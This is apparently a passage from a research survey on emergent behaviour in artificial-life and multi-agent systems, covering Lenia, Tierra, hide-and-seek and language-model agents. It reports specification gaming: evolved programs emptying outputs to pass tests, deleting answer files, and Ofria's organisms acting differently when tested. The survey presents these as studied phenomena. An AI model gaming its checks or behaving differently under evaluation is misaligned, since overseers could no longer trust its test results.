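The higher ranks in Chan's taxonomy of Lenia patterns look more imposed than the lower ones. Biologists group species into genera and families by shared ancestry, but Chan had found no pattern in Lenia that reproduces itself, so he could not base the ranks on descent. He calls the taxonomy tentative and lists objective classification as an open question. The catalogue also reflects his taste, because he found many species by altering patterns by hand and keeping those that survived, stayed stable, looked attractive or seemed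 new.

### Automated search

Chan considered automatic exploration ineffective without artificial intelligence that could recognise patterns. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASAL, a method that uses CLIP for this purpose. CLIP is a vision-language model that turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding. A picture and a phrase that describes it get similar embeddings.

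Let θ stand for the settings of a simulation, x_T(θ) for the embedding of its picture at time T, and p_T for the embedding of a researcher's description. The expression ⟨a, b⟩ measures how similar two embeddings are. ASAL has three objectives:

| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Match a description | Maximise over θ: mean over T of ⟨x_T(θ), p_T⟩ |
| Keep producing novelty | Minimise over θ: mean over T of [max over T′ < T of ⟨x_T(θ), x_T′(θ)⟩] |
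| Find a varied set | Minimise over θ₀ … θₙ: mean over θ and T of [max over θ′ ≠ θ of ⟨x_T(θ), x_T(θ′)⟩] |

The novelty formula compares each picture with the most similar earlier picture from the same run. A simulation scores well if it keeps producing pictures unlike any it produced before. The formula for a varied set compares each simulation with the most similar other simulation, and so favours a set in which no two look much alike.

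Given the descriptions "one cell" and then "two cells", ASAL found a rule under which a cell copies itself. Its search for variety in Boids, where a neural network steers each simulated bird according to its neighbours, found the familiar flocks and birds that snake and circle. In Lenia, it found new patterns that resemble bacteria under a microscope. Kumar and colleagues also scored all 262,144 rules in a family of simple cellular automata for novelty. Conway's Game of Life, the most famous of them, came in the top 5 per cent. This is a useful but loose check on the score, because the top 5 per cent contains about 13,000 rules.

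ASAL relies on CLIP, an image model, to measure novelty. To test how much this choice matters, Kumar and colleagues replaced CLIP with another image model and then with a comparison of raw pixels. Both image models produced far more interesting variety than pixels did, with CLIP slightly ahead. But the researchers judged this by eye, so the result is evidence that CLIP suits human taste and doesn't show how many other differences CLIP misses. ASAL would count two populations that look alike but behave differently as one kind.

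Later projects mostly change where the goals come from. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model, Gemma-3, which proposes a series of new targets for ASAL's search in Lenia. *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (2025) lets people adjust a swarm's rules of behaviour with text prompts. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), the search program sets its own goals as it explores a variant of Lenia. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to both discover and control self-organising patterns.

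Pictures are more useful for studying Lenia than for studying language-model agents. A picture of the TerraLingua grid would show where the agents stood but not what they had promised one another. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) proposes groups of language-model agents as a new medium for artificial life, partly because they communicate in language that researchers can read.

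### Clustering of trajectories

An agent's trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that it leaves in the log. Researchers can sort trajectories into kinds of behaviour without naming any kind in advance. *Behavior Graphs* (2026) does this with data from robots, in steps that would work for most agents:

1. Turn every timestep of every trajectory into an embedding.
2. Average the embeddings over short windows of time and compress the averages into fewer dimensions.
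3. Group the windows with an algorithm called K-means. It starts with K centres, assigns each window to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its windows, and repeats until the assignments settle.
4. Join consecutive windows from the same cluster, so that each trajectory becomes a sequence of behaviours.

On the island, embeddings that recorded an agent's height, speed and distance from the blocks might separate climbing from building. A person could then watch a few windows from each cluster and name the cluster. *Beyond Rewards* (2022) extends clustering to groups of agents. Its method learns clusters of joint behaviour and, at a lower level, clusters of each agent's behaviour, without knowing which policy produced which trajectory.

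Clustering can miss rare behaviour. K-means puts every window into one of its K clusters, so something that happened once is usually grouped with more common behaviour. The clusters can also change with the amount of data. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, found one kind of behaviour when it clustered 60 trajectories but not when it clustered 250. When the number of clusters is fixed, adding trajectories makes each cluster less specific.

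A language model can invent labels as it reads, but these are unstable too. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) reports that the labels change when researchers shuffle the data, whereas K-means can give stable clusters. The paper therefore uses a language model to summarise each interaction and K-means to group the summaries. The model then decides only which clusters to merge. To decide whether to merge two clusters, it reads ten summaries from each and ten from elsewhere.

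Comparing two populations of agents is sometimes more useful than mapping everything they do. *Hodoscope* (2026) summarises and embeds the actions of both populations, then estimates how densely each one fills every region of the embedding space. A region that is dense for one population and nearly empty for the other suggests distinctive behaviour, which a person can identify by reading the actions there. This could expose agents that cheat on a benchmark in a way nobody had thought to check for.

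Embeddings can also show whether agents are becoming more different from one another. *OpenLife* (2026) tracks six language-model agents with a silhouette score, which rises as each agent's outputs become more alike and easier to distinguish from those of the other agents. Because the embeddings reflect content, a rising score means that the agents are occupied with different things, and *OpenLife* does not treat it as a sign of stable personalities.

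### Information that only the group carries

Agents can behave differently from one another without working as a group. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests for group behaviour by asking whether the state of the whole predicts its own future better than the states of the members do. The test uses mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B:

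Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σₖ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

Here V_t is a measurement of the whole group at time t, and X_{k,t} is the state of agent k. A positive Ψ is evidence of synergy, which is information that the agents carry together but not separately.

Suppose there are many pairs of agents. Each agent picks heads or tails at random in each round, but half the pairs always differ and the other half always match. Let V record whether a pair differs. V then predicts its own next value perfectly, which is worth 1 bit, while either agent's choice alone gives no information about that value, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Now suppose that both agents in a pair always make the same choice and never change it, with half the pairs on heads and half on tails. If V is the shared choice, it again gives 1 bit about its next value, but so does each agent's choice, so Ψ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

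This negative result is a limitation because a habit that every agent in a population picks up may well be emergent in the ordinary sense, yet Ψ falls with each agent that adopts it. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that shared information can make the score negative even when synergy exists. They still want researchers to call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergy about outcomes that matter for the task. This definition is much narrower than the one most catalogues of agent behaviour use.

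Riedl therefore adds a test on pairs of agents that separates shared information from synergy:

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; joint future) = unique to i + unique to j + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is information that both agents carry. A group's score is the median synergy across all its pairs of agents. Measuring only pairs misses synergy that needs three or more agents, but Riedl and Rosas note that the full calculation becomes intractable with six or more parts. Researchers also disagree about how to measure redundancy, and the other three terms depend on that choice.

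#### The guessing game

Riedl applied both tests to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and do not know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to respond differently from one another. V is the group's error, and an agent's state is the gap between its guess and an equal share of the target.

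Each of three conditions had 200 groups. A p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| What the agents' prompts contained | Is the typical Ψ above zero? | Do three agents together predict the group's next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rules of the game | Yes (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | No (p = 0.97) |
| The rules and a personal character | Yes (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | No (p = 0.85) |
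| The same, plus an instruction to think about what other agents might do | Yes (p = 0.02) | Yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

The pair test also found synergy in all three conditions, but this is evidence about groups in general, not about any particular group. When Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data, only about 3.5 per cent had a p-value for Ψ below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. The combined result for all 600 groups is still highly significant (p below 10⁻¹⁶), which can happen if most groups have slight synergy. A small, consistent error in the shuffled baseline could have the same effect, but this is less likely because Riedl got similar results with other baselines and corrections.

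The instruction to think about others clearly changed how the groups coordinated, but not, to a significant degree, how often they succeeded. In those groups, a third agent added almost no information beyond the best pair, so the agents seem to have aligned with the group's overall total without forming more complicated partnerships. Across the experiment, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl's explanation is that a group needs both a common aim and different contributions to it.

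Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 also showed strong evidence of synergy, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop the swings. All the results come from one game, which has an obvious choice for V. On the TerraLingua grid, a researcher could choose total energy, the number of living agents or many other quantities as V, and Ψ might be positive for one and negative for another.

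### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen

A catalogue of behaviour is almost certainly incomplete, and ecologists have the same problem when they survey a forest. They estimate how many species they missed from the number they saw only once or twice. The Chao1 estimate of the total is

S + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of kinds seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. As an illustration, imagine that researchers have seen 20 kinds of behaviour, 6 of them once and 3 of them twice. The estimate is 20 + 36/6 = 26, which suggests that they have missed about six kinds.

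*Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020) traces the formula to a 1984 paper by Anne Chao. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the formula to music, explains that it doesn't require knowing how common each kind is, and that it gives a minimum for the number of kinds.

The proof is short. Suppose that kind i turns up λᵢ times on average and that its actual count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then

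f₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ), f₁ = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ), f₂ = ½ Σ λᵢ² e^(−λᵢ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂. Dividing by 2f₂ gives f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂), so the number of unseen kinds is at least what Chao1 adds. The two are equal only if all kinds are equally common. If some kinds are much rarer than others, there are more unseen kinds than Chao1 adds.

The related Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. It is f₁/n, where n is the number of observations. If the 20 kinds in the illustration came from 200 observations, the probability is 6/200, or 3 per cent.

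Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to software testing, with test inputs in place of animals and program behaviours in place of species. Researchers have since applied them to the output of language models. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers can have. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Chao1 to short units of model-written text and finds that the estimated number of kinds depends heavily on how finely it groups the units. With fine grouping, almost every unit was its own kind and the total looked unlimited. With coarser grouping, the same data gave about 191 kinds for one task and 550 for another.

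The estimate in the illustration is just as sensitive. If two of the six kinds seen once are really the same, there are 19 kinds in all, with four seen once and four seen twice, and the estimate falls from 26 to 21.

#### Would it work for agents?

Nobody appears to have published a Chao1 estimate for a simulated population of agents. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, which uses a method related to Good–Turing. They took 5,001 recorded sessions of coding agents, had a language model describe the failures, and clustered the descriptions into 538 kinds. They drew sessions at random and calculated an upper bound on the probability that the next session would contain a new kind of failure. Unlike an ordinary Good–Turing bound, this one stays valid if testers check it after every session and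 stop whenever they are satisfied.

Bringing the bound below 10 per cent took 3,045 sessions on average. The bound covers only how often new failures will occur, and Li and colleagues point out that a failure too rare to show up in testing could still do enormous damage.

Their method requires independent sessions, and they leave groups of interacting agents to future work. Chao1 also requires independence, and without it the estimate can be too low or too high. If agents copy their neighbours, each invention appears many times, few kinds appear only once, and the estimate is too low. Agent 12 on the island avoided repeating its drawings, which would have raised the estimate by adding many kinds seen only once to the record.

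Chao1 also assumes that the set of possible kinds is fixed, whereas a population that learns or evolves may keep adding to it. Labelling errors can distort the estimate too, because a misread episode can easily look like a new kind seen once, and the formula squares the number of kinds seen once. An episode may also belong to more than one kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that a single test input can belong to several species. Similarly, an agent that stacks blocks to reach a peak is both building and climbing.

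Researchers can reduce some of these problems by counting runs instead of episodes. They would record how many runs each kind of behaviour appeared in, and f₁ would be the number of kinds that appeared in only one run. Copying within a run would not affect the counts, and a run could contain any number of kinds. The island study is well suited to this because its thirteen agents never met. In *TerraLingua*, a whole population counts as one run, and five runs of each version are too few for a reliable estimate.

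## What appears in populations that evolve or learn from scratch?

The agents in this section begin as random networks or very short programs, without the habits that language models learn from human writing. Researchers can therefore trace most of what these agents later do to their environment and to the selection or reinforcement learning that changed them.

### Selection and learning

Selection requires copying, variation among the copies, and differences in how well they survive and reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains how to produce all three in a computer. A program copies data that serves as a genome and changes a few parts of it at random. In engineering work, the researcher usually writes a fitness function, a score such as the distance a robot walks, and breeds from the top scorers. In an open-ended world without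 a score, the organisms compete for food, memory or processor time, and those that fail leave no descendants.

Small reproductive advantages compound quickly. If two variants start in equal numbers, and one leaves 1.1 copies per generation while the other leaves 1, the first will be about 117 times as common after 50 generations.

When several agents learn at once by reinforcement learning, the reward stays the same, but what each agent must do to earn it changes as the others learn. In hide-and-seek, for example, a hiding place stops working once the seekers learn how to get in, and the hiders then have something new to learn. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "autocurriculum" for the series of tasks that competing agents set one another in this way. Biologists call the same pattern an evolutionary arms race.

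### Parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer full of programs that copy themselves. Ray, a biologist, treated processor time as the programs' energy and memory, which held about 60,000 instructions, as their living space. A "reaper" removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Mutations came from copying errors. Ray wrote the first program by hand; it had 80 instructions and could only reproduce.

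The parasites depended on how Tierra's programs locate code. In most machine code, a jump instruction gives the exact address of its destination. A Tierran creature instead gives a short pattern, such as 0001, and the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110. Ray borrowed the idea from proteins, which find each other by matching shapes. According to Ray (1995), the first creature marked twelve places in its own code with such patterns, so it could find its beginning, its end and its copying procedure.

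The search can also run past the end of a creature and into its neighbour. A creature can run its neighbour's code, although it cannot write in its neighbour's memory. A mutant that had lost its copying procedure would normally leave no offspring, but next to a complete creature it could use the neighbour's procedure. The mutant was also shorter, which made it quicker to copy, so it spread.

Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that some hosts became immune to parasites, and some parasites then got around the immunity. Hyper-parasites evolved next. They captured and used the parasites' processors to copy themselves, and drove the parasites extinct. The remaining hyper-parasites were nearly identical and evolved into social creatures that could reproduce only in groups. Cheats then invaded the groups by stealing processor time as it passed between members.

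Lehman and colleagues report that Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but that complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," he told the University of Delaware's Messenger. The smallest creature had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the first one.

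The label "parasite" is unusually well founded in Tierra, because anyone can read a creature's code and see whether it has its own copying procedure. Chan, by contrast, sorted Lenia's patterns by form and movement. Ray designed Tierra's pattern search to make programs more tolerant of mutation, but it also happened to let creatures use one another's code.

### Surprises in digital evolution

Lehman and colleagues collected 90 stories from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them, and published 32. In many, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movement. He got tall, rigid bodies that moved fast by falling over. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, scoring each by how high its initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some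 evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, which tipped over and swung its foot into the air without jumping.

GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a sorting program whose tests checked that the output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, candidates scored well if their output matched files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the faulty scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

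Charles Ofria's attempt to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction is the most troubling case for anyone who tests agents. He paused the simulation at every mutation, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms began performing the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and reproduced faster afterwards. He eventually solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent. The organisms didn't need to understand that they were being tested, because the test removed the fast ones that behaved normally in it and so favoured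 fast ones that behaved differently there.

Other stories involve faults in the simulator. Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, which made errors in the physics calculation add up and gave them free energy. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by making its first move an enormous distance away. Its opponents ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to expand their representation of the board to include the move.

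Some solutions were legitimate but unexpected. Researchers looked for the fastest way a six-legged robot could walk with each foot on the ground for a given share of the time. They assumed it could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but one simulated robot turned over and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, small robots could flash a blue light when they found food. Researchers expected competing robots to keep their lights off, but some lit up at the food and drove behind it, where the others could not see them.

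In Avida, a later relative of Tierra, Richard Lenski and colleagues studied how organisms evolve the ability to check whether two numbers are equal. About half the populations evolved it, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In several cases, the line of descent included harmful mutations, two of which halved fitness, before a later mutation completed the function. Only repeated runs could have shown how much the routes differed.

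This collection is good evidence that such surprises happen in many kinds of system. It can't show how often they happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked only for surprises and then picked the best.

### Predators, prey and the Lotka–Volterra equations

In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) asked whether learning agents would reproduce a well-known pattern from ecology. They put 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a map of 1,000 × 1,000 cells. Prey bred at a fixed rate. A predator's health started at 1 and fell by 0.01 every timestep, so one that never ate would starve after 100 steps. Predators could hunt in groups, whose members shared the catch equally. The predators learned by reinforcement learning and shared one network, but each had its own identity code as an input, so two predators could act differently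 in the same situation.

The numbers of both species rose and fell in regular cycles, with the predators about a quarter of a cycle behind the prey. Yang and colleagues compared this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the number of prey, p, and the number of predators, q, change over time:

dp/dt = αp − βpq

dq/dt = δpq − γq

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| αp | Growth of the prey if nothing eats them |
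| βpq | Prey lost to predators, which rises with the number of possible meetings between the two |
| δpq | Growth of the predators, which depends on how much prey they catch |
| γq | Predators that die |

The number of prey stays constant when q = α/β, and the number of predators stays constant when p = γ/δ. Unless both conditions hold, the populations cycle. When prey is plentiful, predators multiply and eat the prey faster than it can breed. The predators then starve, and the prey recovers. The quantity V = −δp + γ ln p − βq + α ln q stays constant throughout, so on a plot of p against q the populations trace the same closed loop forever. Their starting numbers determine which loop they follow.

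The equations fit reasonably well. Yang and colleagues set the prey's birth rate to 0.006 in one simulation and 0.01 in another, and the fitted values of α were 0.0067 and 0.0086. The equations also imply that faster-breeding prey will support more predators without becoming more common, because α appears only in the balance for q. The fitted values are consistent with this, as the balance point moves from about 17,900 predators and 1,600 prey in the first simulation to about 24,100 predators and 1,300 prey in the second.

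The contribution of learning is less clear. Yang and colleagues took predators trained at the lower birth rate, moved them to the higher one and switched learning off. The prey multiplied until they filled the map, and the predators, no longer able to form groups to hunt, died out. This shows only that these predators had to adapt when the birth rate rose, not that individual intelligence is the key to the cycles, as Yang and colleagues conclude. The Lotka–Volterra equations produce cycles without learning, and the rules of the simulation already included breeding prey and starving predators. The agents had to learn to hunt well enough for those rules to produce cycles.

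The "million" in the title comes from a separate experiment with two million predators that could not die. The researchers alternately supplied "sheep", which only a group could catch, and "rabbits", which one predator could catch alone. The share of predators in groups fell almost to zero when rabbits arrived and rose sharply when sheep did. This is what one would expect of agents that each maximise their own reward.

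### Hide-and-seek

At OpenAI, Baker and colleagues trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes, two ramps and random walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game. Hiders earned 1 point at each timestep when the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 otherwise, while seekers received the opposite score. Neither team was directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps.

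| Phase | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chasing | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2. Forts | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramps | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
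| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Box surfing relies on a flaw in the simulated physics that lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent stands on a box and grabs it, the box moves too. The hiders locked the ramps in phase 4, but a locked ramp can still be climbed, so the seekers could use one to get onto a box.

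Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last phase, and OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Agents also found other flaws; for example, some hiders fled the play area behind a shield of boxes.

The researchers identified the phases by watching games and by counting how far objects moved and how many were locked. When forts appeared, hiders moved and locked many more boxes before the seekers were released. Reward is a poor indicator of the phase. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned the surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Larger teams divided the work, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more boxes than a single hider.

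The sequence also depended on the world. All six phases appeared when the walls were random, even with one agent on each side. Without walls, full-sized teams reached only four, and one hider against one seeker reached only two, with the hider using boxes as movable shields. Training on too little experience at a time also prevented the agents from reaching ramp defence.

Baker and colleagues tested what the agents could do outside the game by giving them five other tasks with the same objects and some further training. On three tasks, the agents did slightly better than both untrained networks and agents trained only to explore. On one of the other two, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than untrained networks and ended up no better. It is accurate to say that the hiders built forts in the game, but misleading to describe this as a general skill.

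In another version of the game, hiders had to protect food from seekers. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not yet move, and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food instead. The reward depended only on how much food the seekers ate, so trapping the seekers worked as well as guarding the food and took fewer boxes.

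### The Harvard ecological study

Tierra's tiny programs evolved without a reward. The hide-and-seek agents used neural networks but played a fixed game. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) combined neural networks with open-ended selection in populations that reached more than 60,000 agents.

#### The world and its agents

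The world is a grid of land and water, with up to 1,024 × 1,024 cells. Agents need water, energy and biomass. Energy grows slowly on uneaten biomass, and agents use it as they act. The total biomass never changes. An agent carries some in its body and drops it where it dies, so deaths move food around.

An agent can rest, turn, move forward, eat, attack or reproduce. To reproduce, it must have collected enough spare resources to give to its child. The child receives a copy of the parent's network with a small random change to every weight. There is no reward, and no agent learns during its life. The networks have roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights and no memory, so an agent's choice depends only on what it senses at that moment and on chance.

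All agents sense their own condition and the resources in their cell. Some also have a compass, and others have both a compass and sight, which covers the 7 × 7 cells around them. Bejjani and colleagues could therefore compare populations that differed by only one sense. Most simulations lasted two million steps or until every agent had died.

#### Long trips for food

The first experiments used a world called Beach, with sea and dry land. Agents that began on land soon died of thirst. Those in the sea multiplied, and some wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died there. Each of these deaths moved biomass from sea to land. In a typical population of agents without a compass on a 256 × 256 grid, nearly all the biomass ended up on land, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

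By then, the land had plenty of food for any agent that could fetch it and return to the water. Populations with a compass usually evolved this behaviour, which the researchers call mining. Mining doesn't require much intelligence. An agent can sense how much water it is carrying, so a rule such as "go inland when full and back towards the sea when thirsty" could be enough.

Bejjani and colleagues recorded mining in a run if the free biomass on land fell by at least 10 per cent from its peak. This criterion measures the population's effect on its environment, so no annotator had to judge what any agent was trying to do. The table shows how many runs out of four met it.

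| World size | Starting agents | Compass: mining | Compass: extinct | No compass: mining | No compass: extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The shape of the land also affected whether mining evolved. Among populations with a compass, it evolved in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only two of four around a lake. Walking straight east or west always leads back to water on an island or isthmus, but no rule that simple works around a lake. Mining did not require a compass, since three of the four island populations without one also evolved it.

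#### Foraging by sight and predation

A second set of experiments took place in open ocean, where agents could attack. An attack killed every agent in the 3 × 3 square in front of the attacker. The researchers compared sighted agents with blind ones that had only a compass and the basic senses.

| World size | Average population, sighted | Average population, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
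|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The evidence for foraging by sight is strong. In the 512 × 512 world, sighted agents spent 26 per cent of their actions moving and 53 per cent eating, while blind agents spent 42 per cent moving and 40 per cent eating. Sighted agents also held about twice as much of the world's biomass in their bodies. Agents that could see only 3 × 3 cells did little better than blind ones, and widening the view to 9 × 9 added almost nothing. This pattern is expected if the agents were using sight to find nearby food.

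The evidence for predation is weaker. Sighted agents attacked rarely, in about 1.5 per cent of their actions, and killed about three agents for every four attacks. That kill rate is not clear evidence of skilled hunting, because in the smallest world blind agents had more kills per attack than sighted ones. Blind agents sometimes crowd together, and one attack can then kill several. Bejjani and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the figures hard to interpret. Predation also means eating the victim, and the counts of attacks and kills don't measure how often that happened. Another experiment suggests that selection favoured attacking when it was useful. When the researchers halved the damage of an attack, agents attacked much less often, and populations grew.

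#### What scale changed

Bejjani and colleagues offer limited evidence for their claim that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds. With a compass, mining evolved even in half of the smallest worlds, and sighted agents outnumbered blind ones at every size. Mining without a compass was rare on Beach, but it evolved in one run in the largest world and in one of four 256 × 256 runs that started with 8,192 agents. The clearest case is populations with very small networks, which all died out in the 256 × 256 world but mined and survived in the 512 × 512 one. More often, a larger world made a behaviour more reliable.

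World size had a large effect on reliability. In a further set of 192 runs, populations in 512 × 512 worlds died out at about one twenty-fifth the rate of those in 128 × 128 worlds, and began mining at about six times the rate. The size of the population that a world could support mattered more than the number of agents at the start, which made no clear difference. In worlds of the same size, populations reached similar numbers within 50,000 steps whether they started with 128 agents or 8,192.

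Bejjani and colleagues suggest two reasons: a larger population tries out more mutations, and a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, so more variety survives in the meantime. Aaron Walsman, who led the research, told John that a larger population is also less likely to be wiped out early and has more time to recover.

To test whether a large world simply behaves like many small ones averaged together, the researchers ran four 512 × 512 worlds, sixteen 256 × 256 worlds and sixty-four 128 × 128 worlds, giving each group the same total area. Mining appeared in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, while many of the smallest populations died out. The researchers conclude that a world's size changes how its ecology works.

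This test is less decisive than it seems. If a large world consisted of sixteen separate small ones, each with an even chance of dying out, all sixteen would die out in only about one run in 65,000. The large world would therefore almost never go extinct, even if size changed nothing else.

The Beach populations without a compass provide better evidence. All four in the table's 128 × 128 worlds died out within about 90,000 steps. Sixteen separate patches of that size would probably not last much longer, yet three of the four 512 × 512 populations lasted more than 940,000 steps. Size itself therefore seems to matter, though geometry may explain part of the effect. A world four times as wide has sixteen times the area but only about four times the shoreline, so a smaller share of its agents wanders ashore at any moment.

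### Softmax

The company Softmax also uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, but wants to understand how agents come to share goals. Softmax's *Align to flourish* describes "organic alignment", in which the members of a group depend on one another and share the goal of the whole group's flourishing, as the cells of a body do. The company trains agents in simple, game-like worlds. It first wants small groups to learn to align, then plans to treat successful groups as larger agents that can form groups of their own. It eventually hopes to include people. *Align to flourish* describes this plan but reports no results.

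The older work shows why Softmax's programme could be difficult. Hiders cooperated because they received the same reward, and Yang and colleagues' predators left their groups as soon as rabbits appeared. Tierra's social creatures depended on one another, but cheats still invaded them. Softmax would have to show that agents keep a common goal even when they can do better by abandoning it.

### Which pressures produced which behaviour

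| World | Pressure | Behaviour | What the researchers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Short programs copy faster, and memory is limited | Parasites, immunity and cheating | Little of interest for perhaps years |
| Sims's creatures on land | A score for average speed | Tall bodies that fall over | Limbs or snake-like movement |
| Ofria's organisms | A test that removes fast reproducers | No reproduction during the test | No further increase in speed |
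| Predators and prey | Starvation, and prey that may need a group to catch it | Hunting, grouping and population cycles | They were looking for such cycles but still found them surprising |
| Hide-and-seek | The other team's latest strategy | Forts, ramps and box surfing | Nothing after ramp defence |
| Beach | Food on land and water in the sea | Mining | Not stated |
| Ocean | Scattered food and dangerous neighbours | Foraging by sight, and perhaps predation | They did not expect sight to make populations so stable |

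In most of these worlds, the researchers chose the pressure and could have guessed roughly what it would favour. They were much worse at predicting how the agents would respond. The response often depended on a detail the researchers had included for another reason, such as Tierra's pattern search, the fixed inputs in Ofria's test or the force that moves an agent in mid-air. Results were easier to predict when a new ability had an obvious use, such as sight for finding food.

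No one knows how often researchers are surprised. Surprising results are more likely to be retold, and people tend to overestimate how predictable a result was once they know it. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about their surprises, but a survey would rely on memory. Researchers would get a better answer by writing down their predictions before each run.

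## What appears when language-model agents play repeated games?

Unlike agents that evolve or learn from scratch, language-model agents may bring a pattern of behaviour from their training data instead of developing it together. Small games make this easier to investigate. The rules fit in a paragraph, so anyone can check whether the instructions already asked for the behaviour. The outcomes are choices and points, which need no interpretation. Games are also cheap to repeat. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) report that a ten-generation run cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, such simple games leave out most of what agents do elsewhere.

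### The naming game

A convention is a shared choice between options that would work equally well, such as which side of the road to drive on. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language-model agents form conventions without being told to.

In their game, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. Each agent can see its own choice, its partner's choice and the points from each of its last five games. The prompt describes a game between two players without mentioning a population, and agents earn no points for agreement across the whole group.

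The researchers measured how often Llama 3.1 70B chooses each letter after various short histories. The example below uses those figures for four agents choosing between Q and M.

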